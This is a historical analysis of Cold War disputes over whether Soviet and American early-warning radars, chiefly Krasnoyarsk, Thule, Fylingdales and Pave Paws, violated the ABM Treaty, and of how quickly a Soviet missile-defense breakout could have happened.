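Published distances for the radar vary widely because some are measured from the Mongolian border and others from the sea. Bill Gertz's *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (1985) put the site more than 450 miles (about 725 kilometers) from the border, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* put it more than 465 miles (750 kilometers) away. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* put it "about 1,000 miles inland", which is close to the distance to the nearest Arctic coast, but the article does not explain the figure and misplaces the radar in Kazakhstan. Mind.ua gives 3,000 kilometers to the Arctic shore, which is too far for the nearest coast but about right for the East Siberian Sea, roughly in the direction the radar faced.

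The extent of Soviet territory in front of the radar mattered more than the radar's distance from Mongolia. According to the Los Angeles Times, the radar faced across 2,500 miles (4,000 kilometers) of Soviet territory, which is about the distance northeast from the site to the Bering Sea. The same radar on the Mongolian border would still have been illegal, because it would still have faced inward.

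### Was it a space-tracking radar?

The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in the autumn of 1983. Gertz, a reporter at *The Washington Times*, obtained a secret 1984 government report that described the exchange. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction until the two sides had settled the question. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track Soviet manned spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk, and would also help verify that both sides were keeping their obligations in outer space. Agreed Statement F exempted radars used for either purpose, space tracking or verification, from the treaty's size limit.

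Ellis replied that the radar was in the wrong place for this work. It could not observe the launch, entry into orbit or landing of Soviet manned spacecraft, and it would not improve existing coverage even for orbits inclined at up to 70 degrees to the equator. Both launch sites are far to the west, while the radar faced northeast. But it would be very good at detecting American missiles coming from the northeast, where Soviet early-warning coverage had its one large gap. It also closely resembled radars that the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars. Both antenna faces leaned back at an angle suited to targets rising over the horizon, as warning radars generally do.

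Starodubov's claim was partly true. Podvig thinks the Soviets would certainly have used the radar to track satellites, as they did with their other warning radars. But this secondary use would not have made the radar legal, because the exceptions in Statement F lifted only the size limit. A radar that also gave early warning was still subject to Article VI(b), which applied to early-warning radars of any size.

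Few Western experts accepted the Soviet explanation. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that several prominent supporters of arms control publicly rejected it, including Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. By April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published a satellite photograph from a Swedish company, Space Media Network, that appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

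### Could it have managed a missile defense?

Some American officials made the more alarming charge that the radar would manage a missile defense covering much of Soviet Asia by tracking warheads, assigning interceptors to them and judging which ones had been destroyed. Twenty senators took this view in a letter that Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, forwarded to the president in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* in July 1988. They argued that the radar would have about ten times the power of each planned Safeguard radar and that it stood near many important missile bases. They also pointed out that the Soviets had given up at least six minutes of warning by building it so far inland.

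High power is weak evidence, because a warning radar needs it to search a large area of sky. The lost warning time is harder to explain, since a government that wants only warning should put its radar as far forward as it can. But Podvig's account suggests that the shorter warning mattered little in this direction. The United States could have exploited the gap only with Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific. They were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so the United States was unlikely to start a war with them.

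The physicist Michael Lewis proposed a more limited military purpose in *Krasnoyarsk radar*, an April 1985 article in The Christian Science Monitor. The United States was about to deploy the more accurate Trident D-5 missile, which would threaten Soviet silos. Lewis thought the Soviets might want the option of defending some of their missiles, though not their cities, and might have begun with the radar because it took longest to build. This explanation fits the radar's location, but it assumes that the radar could support such a defense in a nuclear war.

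There is some reason to doubt that, because the radar had neither the hardened building nor the higher UHF frequency of the American Perimeter Acquisition Radar. The Daryal type operated in the VHF band, at 150 to 200 megahertz (wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters). Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere strip electrons from the air, and the resulting cloud absorbs radio waves. The loss in decibels falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a radar at 150 megahertz would suffer about nine times the loss of one at 450.

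The long wavelength was less of a problem for accuracy, because the 80-meter receiving antenna was wide enough to form a beam about as narrow as the SPY-1's.

The CIA shared some of these doubts. Michael Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, had told Congress in writing that such radars were vulnerable to direct attack and nuclear blackout. Gates also said that analysts disagreed about how well they could manage a missile defense. Another CIA official, Lawrence Gershwin, had told Congress that the radar could send its tracks to other radars, which would then guide the interceptors. He added that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defense.

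Gershwin's version of the charge is the most plausible. The radar might have helped a missile defense in the opening minutes of an attack, but the Soviets could not have relied on it for long. A legal radar of the same type on the border could have given similar help, though warheads headed for the interior would have left its field of view sooner.

### Why did Moscow build it there?

Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained the location more simply, as a way to save money. Krepon quotes their 1995 book, *The Big Five*. To cover the northeast legally, the Soviets would have had to build somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was harsh and there was no infrastructure to support construction. The site near Krasnoyarsk was much easier to supply. After a long debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff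 chose Krasnoyarsk. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that nobody foresaw "such serious political complications".

Soviet planners already had experience with Arctic construction because they were building another Daryal radar at Pechora. According to Mind.ua, building on permafrost cost three times as much as building farther south, and the experience at Pechora persuaded them to reject sites near Norilsk and Yakutsk. Podvig writes that the Soviets hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking radar.

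Savel'yev and Detinov wrote after the fact and had some interest in making the decision look harmless. Better evidence comes from an internal note of December 24, 1986, more than two years before the Soviet Union gave in. Its writer, Vitaly Katayev (1986), was an arms control specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee and had no reason to mislead American readers. He wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. He described its purpose as covering the northeastern direction of missile attack, not tracking satellites.

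The note does not mention a missile defense. It is only a short reference paper, so the omission does not prove that nobody had considered one. But given the omission, the radar's frequency and its unprotected buildings, the most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted early warning at a lower cost.

### What the visitors saw in 1987

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site with four congressional staff members and two scientists. They were the first Westerners to see it from the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) describes the four-hour tour. The group visited several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home concrete samples.

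They found cheap materials, poor workmanship and no sign of reinforcement against a nuclear blast. The buildings had ordinary windows on most floors and relied on outside power. Satellites could not have shown most of this. These findings were strong evidence that the radar was not meant to work through a nuclear battle.

But the visitors could not be sure they had seen everything the builders had installed. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times commentary on the trip, mentions missing connectors, screw holes that looked used, and gauge cables that appeared to have been cut.

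The delegation also concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", because it was not yet working and so not yet "deployed". The commentary rejected this, pointing out that the treaty counted facilities under construction and that the United States defined "deploy" as placing something at a location. The treaty's explicit rule on construction, in Article II, covered ABM components and not warning radars, which gave the delegation's reading slight support in the text. But that reading would have defeated the purpose of the limits, because the other side would have had no right to object to a radar until it was switched on, after years of construction.

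State Department spokesman Charles Redman warned that the visit might be a publicity exercise before a meeting of the two foreign ministers, and repeated that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter.

### How the Soviet position changed

The Soviet government first tried to trade Krasnoyarsk for American concessions. It wanted the United States to give up its new warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales, which it considered illegal. Later it wanted the United States to accept a strict reading of the treaty that prohibited testing the space-based missile defenses Reagan hoped to develop.

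| Date | Soviet offer or action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | United States gives up the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | Construction stops | None |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the equipment, keep the buildings | United States accepts the strict reading |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space research center | None stated |
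| May 1989 | Dismantle everything, according to press reports | United States accepts the strict reading |
| September 1989 | Dismantle everything | None |

In a private Soviet leadership paper from November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues suggested extending the halt in construction for more than a year if the United States did the same at Fylingdales and agreed to talks on its radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They still treated the radar as something to trade eleven months after Katayev had conceded that it breached the treaty.

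The United States refused to trade, arguing that it should not have to make concessions to get a violation corrected. In the summer of 1988, Reagan's advisers debated whether to go further and declare a "material breach", a serious violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Under international law, this would give the United States the right to suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. Powell's paper reports that the government's experts all considered the ban on such radars essential to the treaty. Most of them thought Krasnoyarsk met the definition, because the completed work had already used up part of the warning time that the ban was meant to provide.

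Opponents of a declaration pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and that the United States might look weak if it declared a material breach and then did nothing. Under both options in Powell's paper, the United States would instead pressure the Soviets by refusing to sign any treaty on strategic weapons or on defense and space until they corrected the violation.

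The debate itself may have had some effect. In July 1988, Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms negotiator, offered to dismantle the radar's equipment. The Los Angeles Times thought he was responding to news that Reagan's advisers had recommended declaring a material breach. Karpov still maintained that the radar was for tracking "space objects".

Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave up that claim in September 1989, when he met Secretary of State James Baker at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to Krepon, he told Baker that the Krasnoyarsk station was an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had built it at that site for convenience and to save money, and that they would dismantle it. The next month, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty.

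Shevardnadze was only partly convincing when he implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, who needed time to learn "the whole truth". Katayev's note shows that at least one official on the party's staff understood the problem by the end of 1986, although it does not show who read it. Shevardnadze had also signed the November 1987 paper, which laid out the American case in detail. He acknowledged that the leadership had known of the violation for some time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

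Krepon thinks Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar because he wanted and needed a treaty reducing strategic weapons. Shevardnadze gave parliament a similar reason, saying the decision opened the way to such an agreement. If that was the reason, the American refusal to sign new treaties mattered more than anything the Standing Consultative Commission did, and it worked only because the Soviet government wanted something the United States could withhold. In 1983 the United States had no such leverage, and Starodubov could refuse to stop construction.

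The dispute took just over six years to settle, from July 1983 to September 1989, about as long as the Soviets would have needed to finish the radar. Early detection gave the United States time to respond, but if construction had continued, the radar might have been close to operating when Shevardnadze met Baker.

### Why the buildings had to come down

In July 1988, the Soviets offered to remove the radar's equipment but leave its buildings in place. This offer was almost worthless to the United States because the buildings were nearly empty. Most of the work so far had gone into the structures, which the Soviets could have kept and fitted with new equipment later.

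In September 1988, Paul Nitze, by then a special adviser to Reagan, and James Timbie, a State Department official, explained the problem to Secretary of State George Shultz. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, their paper, set two conditions. The Soviets had to eliminate the site's early-warning capability and ensure that building a large radar there would again take as long as the two governments had envisioned in 1972. Nitze and Timbie wrote that both governments had recognized at the time that large radars took the longest to prepare, and that the treaty limited them for this reason.

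In 1987 the radar was perhaps two years from completion, compared with at least nine when construction began. Removing the few installed parts would have barely lengthened that time. Nitze and Timbie therefore wanted the Soviets to destroy the transmitting and receiving antennas and the two buildings that held them. They were willing to let the power supply and support buildings remain, if experts agreed that this met both conditions. Keeping them would have shortened the work on a future radar somewhat, but it would have let the Soviets recover part of their investment.

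Demolition began later than the agreement suggested. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported that the Soviets had not started, though they might be preparing to. That October the newspaper *Rabochaya Tribuna* described the radar's "sad fate" in an article about taking a sledgehammer to a secret installation. Readers wrote in to suggest other uses for the site. Some of their letters appear in an American government translation, FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991).

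Russia built a warning radar in the same area after the treaty ended. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) describes satellite images in which the radar was almost complete. The radar entered full service in December 2017.

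## Did the American radars at Thule, Fylingdales and the Pave Paws sites break the treaty?

The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in the autumn of 1983. The Soviet Union soon responded by objecting to American plans for new warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales. It also objected to the Pave Paws warning radars inside the United States, and in 2000 Russia added a charge about a radar in Norway.

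| Site | New radar | Began operating | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland | Phased array with two faces | 1987 | Outside US territory |
| Fylingdales, England | Phased array with three faces | About 1992 | Outside US territory |
| Georgia and Texas | Pave Paws phased arrays with two faces | 1986 and 1987 | Wide view over the US interior |
| Vardø, Norway | Globus II | By 2000 | Support for a US missile defense |

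The charge about Thule and Fylingdales was the strongest, and several of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty agreed with it.

### What the United States built overseas

Thule and Fylingdales belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the United States built around 1960 to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. When the two governments signed the treaty, both stations used rotating dishes and large fixed reflectors. In July 1983, the same month an American satellite photographed Krasnoyarsk, the Air Force hired the electronics company Raytheon to install a phased array at Thule. Raytheon built it on top of an existing radar building, and it began operating in mid-1987. Work started in 1989 on a phased array at Fylingdales, housed in a new building near the old radars.

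Both phased arrays far exceeded the treaty's general size limit. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, each face emits an average of 255 kilowatts from an antenna of 515 square meters, so its power-aperture product is more than 40 times the limit. Agreed Statement F exempted warning radars only if they complied with Article VI, so the dispute was about where the radars stood.

### Was a new radar on an old site still the old radar?

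Thule is in Greenland and Fylingdales is in England, so neither site could meet the rule in Article VI(b) that early-warning radars deployed "in the future" must be on the periphery of the deploying country's own territory. The United States had to argue that replacing an old radar did not count as deploying a new one.

American officials began their argument with the word "future". In its June 1972 letter recommending that Nixon send the treaty to the Senate, the State Department wrote that existing warning radars "would not be affected". In the 1988 instructions in Foreign Relations of the United States, officials also argued that neither side had proposed a limit on modernizing those radars, so the treaty did not need to give permission for it. In their view, the exemption covered the two sites for as long as the United States used them for early warning, whatever equipment stood there.

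The 1972 sentence gives this argument little support. It concerns radars that already existed, and it comes right after one explaining that Article VI would prohibit new warning radars in other countries. The sentence clearly protected the old dishes at Thule, but it left open what could replace them. The right to modernize in Article VII did not cover warning radars, and even that right was subject to the treaty's other limits, which the State Department said included Article VI.

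Replacing mechanically steered radars with large phased arrays made the American position harder to defend, because the treaty limited large phased arrays much more strictly. A right to modernize a radar would not automatically include a right to replace it with a more restricted type. For example, a country could replace a fixed ABM radar, but not with a mobile one, which Article V banned.

Some officials compared Thule to a grandfather's ax that has had two new handles and a new head but is still his ax. In the 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion article, the writer replied that the owner had turned the ax into a chain saw, and that "chain saws are illegal". He thought the comparison was even weaker at Fylingdales, where he expected the new radar to stand miles from the old ones and perhaps operate alongside them. He was wrong about the distance, but the old radars did keep working until the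 new one was ready. The United States planned to dismantle them soon afterward.

If the exemption covered sites, as the United States argued, the Soviets could also have replaced the inward-facing Hen House radar at Balkhash with a modern phased array many times as powerful. The United States would probably have objected, as it did to the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

American officials also used the word "deploy" more broadly when they accused the Soviets. In the 1980s the Soviets moved two ABM radars, which NATO called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, from the Sary Shagan test range to an electronics plant near Gomel, in what is now Belarus. According to the 1988 instructions, building a base for the Flat Twin's pedestal was enough to begin an illegal deployment, even though the radar was not working. The cases differ because Gomel had no older radar to replace, but it is hard to see why a pedestal base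 would count as the start of a deployment if a complete new radar at Thule did not.

The United States had a better argument based on the rule's purpose. According to the 1988 instructions, the two sides had wanted to keep radars with ABM potential out of the interior while preserving early warning. Thule was good for warning but poorly placed for defending American cities, because a warhead passing over it on the way to Washington still has about 4,200 kilometers to fly, which takes more than 11 minutes, and soon leaves the radar's view.

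American officials also pointed out that the Soviets had claimed a right to replace their own aging warning radars with large phased arrays, and considered it inconsistent for them to deny the United States the same right. The argument was fair, but it did not settle the legal question, because Soviet replacements on the border that faced outward would have been legal even if they counted as new radars.

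### What American experts concluded

The Aspen Strategy Group, a panel of American security specialists, studied the question in 1986 and concluded that the treaty did not provide "a strong legal base" for putting large phased arrays at the two stations. Its co-chairman was Brent Scowcroft, later national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush.

William Perry, who had been responsible for treaty compliance at the Pentagon under President Carter, joined in this conclusion. The Reagan administration had claimed that Carter's officials approved the radars, but Perry said he had never done so. The claim seems to have rested on a low-level study that no senior official had adopted. In April 1980 the Air Force told Congress that it had decided not to build phased arrays at Thule and Fylingdales, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. This is some of the best evidence against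 the later American position, because the Air Force gave its view before the dispute began and had no reason to invent a legal obstacle to its own radars.

The treaty's American negotiators disagreed about whether the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales broke it. Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, thought they probably did, as did Raymond Garthoff, its executive secretary, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser. Sidney Graybeal, who had also been on the delegation and became the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, strongly defended both radars. In 1987 Rhinelander rated them on a scale from zero (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest possible violation), giving Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70.

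Those ratings seem about right. The treaty's text favors the Soviet reading, but it does not define "deploy" or mention replacing warning radars. The negotiating record might have shown what the two sides intended, but it was still classified when these experts gave their views. Krasnoyarsk was a clearer violation, because there was no older radar there and the Soviets had to misstate its purpose to defend it.

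### Did the Pave Paws radars face outward?

The Air Force built Pave Paws mainly to detect missiles fired from submarines. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first two radars began operating in 1980, in Massachusetts and California. Two later ones, in Georgia and Texas, completed the ring of radars on its southern side. The Soviets objected to the radars' 240-degree view. They could not object on the same grounds as they did to Thule, because all four Pave Paws radars stood on American territory.

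The southern radars were some distance inland. Coordinates in FortWiki's *SLBM Detection Systems*, a list on a military history wiki, put the Georgia radar about 250 kilometers from the Atlantic. The Texas radar was about 160 kilometers from the Mexican border and about 470 kilometers from the Gulf of Mexico. Both were closer to the edge of the United States than the Soviet radar at Pechora was to the edge of the Soviet Union, and the United States accepted Pechora's location. The Soviets would have had trouble objecting to the American sites without giving up Pechora.

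The complaint about the view inland was more serious. A Pave Paws radar cannot point its beam lower than three degrees above the horizon, so at long range it sees only objects high in space. If an object is at distance r and at an angle e above the horizon, its altitude is roughly

h ≈ r sin e + r²/(2R)

where R is the Earth's radius. In the earlier example, a long-range interceptor met a warhead at an altitude of 200 kilometers. Setting h to 200 kilometers and e to three degrees gives a distance of about 1,300 kilometers. Within that distance, the radar could follow a warhead all the way down to the interception. Power was not the limiting factor, since the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that the radar can detect a warhead at about 2,700 kilometers.

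If the border were straight, a radar 160 kilometers inside the country would cover about 1.3 million square kilometers of home territory in this way, and one 250 kilometers inside would cover about 1.5 million. Each figure is between a sixth and a fifth of the area of the contiguous United States. The same calculation for all four Pave Paws radars gives a total of about 60 percent of that area, though the real share would be smaller because some of the coverage overlaps and some falls over the sea or neighboring countries.

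The Soviets were therefore right that the radars could observe warheads over much of the country. But the treaty did not limit coverage, so the Pave Paws radars were probably legal. They were also poor at guiding interceptors. Their beam was about 75 kilometers wide at a distance of 2,000 kilometers, and as built they could measure range only to within about 150 meters.

American officials did not want to discuss such details. The 1988 instructions told the delegation not to give the Soviets any information on Pave Paws or compare it with the former Safeguard radar in North Dakota, which the Air Force had kept for early warning. The officials may only have been protecting military secrets, but the comparison would also have helped the Soviet case. Soviet leaders had written in their November 1987 paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, that radars of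 the Pave Paws type had similar characteristics to ABM radars.

With the Cold War over, the Air Force stopped operating the most disputed radars, those in Georgia and Texas, in September 1995. *PAVE Phased Array Warning System (PAWS) at Eldorado Air Force Station (AFS)* notes that the Air Force could quickly bring them back. The Air Force later moved the Texas equipment to Clear, Alaska, to replace another mechanically steered radar from the old warning system. That project lasted from 1997 to 2001, so installing a large radar took about four years even when the electronics already existed.

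### Why Moscow could not trade these radars for Krasnoyarsk

The United States turned down the Soviet offer of October 1985, which covered both Thule and Fylingdales. The Soviets then reportedly offered in 1986 to trade Krasnoyarsk for Thule alone. In late 1987, Soviet leaders were still considering similar deals, including one in which all three radars would be mothballed and both sides would drop their accusations.

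The Reagan administration refused the trade because it would have put the American radars, which officials maintained were legal, on the same legal footing as Krasnoyarsk, which they considered illegal. It also refused because the United States would have given up more immediate capability, since by late 1986 the Thule radar was nearly complete and Krasnoyarsk was still years from operating. The Los Angeles Times article predicted that the United States would lose both radars even if it traded only Thule, because Congress would probably cancel the one at Fylingdales before construction began.

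*What matters at Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the Soviets had renewed their offer at the treaty review in Geneva that summer. They would remove the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment in exchange for the strict reading of the treaty. Later in the meeting, they again demanded that the United States dismantle the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. The editorial objected that, under the offer, the Soviets would stop violating the treaty only if the United States promised to keep obeying it. But it also criticized the Reagan administration for accusing the Soviets so publicly that they had no graceful way to back down.

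The Los Angeles Times article proposed another settlement. It estimated that each country would have eight large phased-array radars once those being built or planned were finished. Both sides could keep all of them but build more only by mutual agreement. Neither could turn an antenna to face a new direction, add a face or change a radar's frequency. Most of these rules would have been easier to verify by satellite than a government's claims about a radar's purpose. But the proposal would have made the Krasnoyarsk radar legal, and the United States insisted that it be demolished.

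The Soviet charges also carried less weight because the Soviet government did not hold up other agreements over them. The United States did so over Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviets wanted a treaty on strategic weapons too much to do the same over Thule. After they agreed to dismantle Krasnoyarsk without conditions, Shevardnadze asked only for inspections of the two American radars. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit them.

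Ten years later, the Congressional Research Service background report *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars* (2000) stated that the two countries had resolved the dispute in the Standing Consultative Commission. It gives no date or terms, so it is unclear whether they formally settled the dispute or the Soviets stopped pressing it. It also describes the American view that the new equipment made the radars more reliable without changing what they could do. That is hard to accept, because the old dishes could track far fewer objects.

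### The dispute over Vardø

In 2000 the Russian Defense Ministry accused the United States of using a radar at Vardø, a Norwegian town about 60 kilometers from the Russian border, to spy on Russian missile tests. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reported the ministry's claim that a radar operating there since 1988, Globus I, was too weak to track every Russian test. The ministry said the Americans therefore built a larger one, Globus II, tested it in California in 1995 and gave it to Norway's military intelligence service. American and Norwegian officials replied that the radar tracked only space debris, though Norway's defense minister declined to discuss its intelligence work.

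Spying on missile tests would not have broken the treaty. Globus II had a steerable dish, so it did not fall under the limit on large phased arrays, which exempted verification radars anyway. An unnamed Russian general made the more important charge, that Vardø was "the last link" in a chain of radars that would guide American interceptors. If that had been true, the United States would have violated the ban on ABM components abroad. A Pentagon official denied that the radar was part of any missile defense or would become part of one.

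Theodore Postol, a missile-defense expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the radar violated the spirit of the treaty. He said it could track warheads and decoys for 10 to 15 minutes and record their echoes in detail. American engineers could use such data to design a defense that was better at telling the two apart. But collecting data for design is different from tracking warheads during an attack, and the treaty did not clearly prohibit it.

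The general compared Vardø to Krasnoyarsk. In both cases, a government claimed that a radar tracked objects in space, although its location better suited a military purpose. The general and Postol both said that a debris radar should be closer to the equator. Satellites in near-polar orbits pass over the far north on every revolution, however, which weakens this argument. Stronger evidence of a military purpose is that an intelligence service ran the radar, close to a Russian missile test site. Postol suggested dismantling Globus II or turning it off during Russian tests. The Russian Defense Ministry said it did not plan to ask for an inspection.

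### How the warning radars became part of a missile defense

By then the United States was planning to use its warning radars in a missile defense. The Clinton administration wanted to place 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. The warning radars at Thule, Fylingdales, Clear and the two remaining Pave Paws sites would track the incoming warheads. The Congressional Research Service explained that this would conflict with the treaty's bans on giving non-ABM radars an ABM role and on placing ABM components abroad.

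The Clinton administration acknowledged the problem in January 2000, when it proposed a protocol that would have let both countries use existing warning radars as ABM radars for a limited national defense. Russia refused to discuss it. Denmark wanted any use of Thule to respect existing international agreements, and a committee of the British House of Commons warned the United States not to assume Britain's full cooperation. The legal obstacle disappeared when the United States left the treaty in 2002, and Denmark and Britain later agreed to the upgrades. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the California radar became part of the defense in 2004, Fylingdales in 2007 and Thule in 2011. The radars at Clear and Cape Cod followed.

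The upgrades did not change the radars' antennas, power or frequency. Raytheon replaced the computers, the communications equipment and the electronics that generate and receive the signal, and rewrote the software. About 80 percent of the existing equipment stayed in place. The new electronics could use a wider band of frequencies, which improves range measurement. Echoes from two objects separated by a distance d arrive 2d/c apart, where c is the speed of light. A signal with bandwidth B can separate echoes about 1/B apart, so the smallest distance the radar can resolve is

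d = c/(2B)

The original Pave Paws radars had a tracking bandwidth of one megahertz, which gives a range resolution of 150 meters. The upgraded radars can use up to 30 megahertz, which gives a resolution of five meters. Their beams are as wide as before, and they still cannot distinguish a warhead from a good decoy.

Each side was partly right in the 1980s. The Pentagon explained in 1996 that the radars as built could not support a missile defense, because they did not track each missile for long enough or predict its path accurately enough. This supports the American claim that they were not ABM radars. But the Soviets had reason to worry about what the radars could become, since the United States later fixed both problems by upgrading the existing radars. The upgrade would not have changed the radars' size as the treaty measured it, or how they looked in a satellite photograph.

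The distance of Thule and Fylingdales from the United States was also less of a safeguard than American experts had assumed. A radar far forward can track a missile early, so the defense can launch a long-range interceptor sooner and perhaps have time for a second shot. According to the Congressional Research Service, the three radars in the United States could provide enough coverage against an attack from East Asia, but not against one from the Middle East. The upgrade schedule allowed about two and a half years from approval to delivery of the first improved radar. That was half the time the Army had needed to build the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, although Raytheon had already begun developing the equipment.

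## How fast could the Soviet Union have broken out, and would the radars have given warning?

American negotiators wanted to limit large radars so that the Soviet Union could not build a nationwide defense before the United States had time to respond. Later American estimates of how long a Soviet breakout would take ranged from two years to more than twelve. The gap came mostly from disagreement about what the Soviets had in storage, which satellites could not show.

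### American estimates from 1970 to 1990

In 1970 the Soviet program was shrinking. American intelligence had once predicted that the Soviets would deploy thousands of Galosh interceptors, the long-range missiles of the Moscow system, across the country. Instead they slowed construction at Moscow in 1968 and finished only four of what appeared to be eight launch complexes. They probably cut back because they recognized that an attacker could beat the system by saturating it or exhausting its interceptors, according to Burr's summary of a CIA memorandum from August 1970.

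A 1978 American government report on Soviet compliance considered a newer Soviet system, then in testing, that crews could install faster. The report estimated that one site would take about half a year to build and a nationwide defense "a matter of years".

The intelligence agencies became more worried in the 1980s. The CIA (1982) and the other agencies produced a comprehensive estimate for President Reagan's national security adviser. It covered an improved Moscow defense within the treaty's limits, a larger Moscow defense, a widespread defense, and what might follow if either side left the treaty. The judgments on widespread defenses in a later estimate, reproduced by CVCE (2013), were revised to match it. In the mid-1980s, the agencies wrote in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict* that they were "concerned" about the Soviet commitment to strategic defense, including the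 potential to deploy widespread missile defenses. By April 1986 the CIA (1986) was "especially concerned". The agencies were judging what the Soviets were capable of, which is a weaker claim than saying they planned to do it.

In early 1988, newspapers reported on a leaked intelligence estimate and suggested that a breakout had already begun. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher 1989), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, relied on these reports. It claimed that the Soviet Union would have needed close to a decade to build a nationwide defense in the early 1970s, but only about two years by 1989.

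General Robert Herres, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 1988 that the newspaper reports were "erroneous". That year the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) Organization, which ran Reagan's program to develop a nationwide American missile defense, estimated that the Soviets would need until after 2000 to deploy thousands of interceptors, even if they left the treaty immediately. This estimate is more convincing because a greater Soviet threat would have helped the organization argue for its own budget.

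| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US compliance report | Half a year for one site, years for the whole country |
| 1983 | Heritage Foundation | Breakout possible "soon" |
| 1988 | SDI Organization | Nationwide defense not before 2000 |
| 1989 | Fisher | Nationwide defense in about two years |
| 1989 | Paul Wolfowitz, under secretary of defense | Breakout "unlikely" for at least five years |
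| 1990 | Bush administration | Soviets "may be preparing" a nationwide defense |

Wolfowitz was judging whether the Soviets would break out, while the SDI Organization and Fisher were estimating how long it would take them. In its February 1990 compliance report, the Bush administration gave no date. It based its charge on the "totality" of Soviet activities but acknowledged that recent Soviet steps, including the promise to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, might change its judgment.

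### A defense built from legal radars

The Reagan and Bush administrations worried that the Soviets could assemble a nationwide defense from parts they already had. The new Pechora-class warning radars would track missiles at long range, smaller transportable radars would guide the interceptors, and the factories that supplied Moscow's missile defense would make them. The Bush administration warned that the Pechora-class radars "could constitute" a major part of such a defense, the part that would take longest to build, even though all of them except the one at Krasnoyarsk appeared to comply with the treaty.

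If that was right, the Soviets could legally do the slowest work before breaking out. Harold Brown had a similar fear in 1971 about radars near Moscow. His argument applied to the warning radars only to the extent that they could support a missile defense.

The radars had limited ability to do so because they faced outward and were vulnerable to nuclear blackout. They were also few and fragile. The Bush administration counted eight besides Krasnoyarsk. Aiming two warheads at each of the eight would use 16 of the United States' more than 11,000 strategic weapons. The CIA said that many people would doubt the value of a defense that depended so heavily on a few vulnerable facilities.

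Fisher counted at least twelve Pechora-class radars, ten of them already operating, and reported that at least six had exchanged data as a network. Such exchanges would help with early warning as well as missile defense. A test in which these radars passed tracks to the smaller radars that guided interceptors would have been stronger evidence of missile defense. Fisher wrote that the Soviets had successfully tested an integrated system of radars and interceptors in 1984. A Pentagon spokesman said in 1988 that there was no evidence of tests coordinating the Pechora-class radars with the transportable ones.

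### Interceptors and the Moscow system

The Moscow system is the best evidence of how quickly the Soviets could build a missile defense. They began modernizing it in 1978, and it took them about twelve years to reach the 100 launchers the treaty allowed. In that time they built Pill Box, the four-sided radar at Pushkino, improved the Galosh interceptor, and added a fast short-range interceptor, similar to the American Sprint, that NATO called Gazelle. Even then, it was doubtful that Pill Box could manage a battle without the older Dog House and Cat House radars.

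Fisher reported signs that factories at Tyumen and Gomel would eventually make close to 3,000 interceptors, enough for 30 defenses the size of Moscow's at 100 per site. To finish them in two years, the Soviets would have had to complete 15 a year, when Moscow's alone had taken twelve years. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because the Moscow project included development work and the Soviets had no need to hurry it. But it shows how much Fisher's estimate depended on a large stock of finished components.

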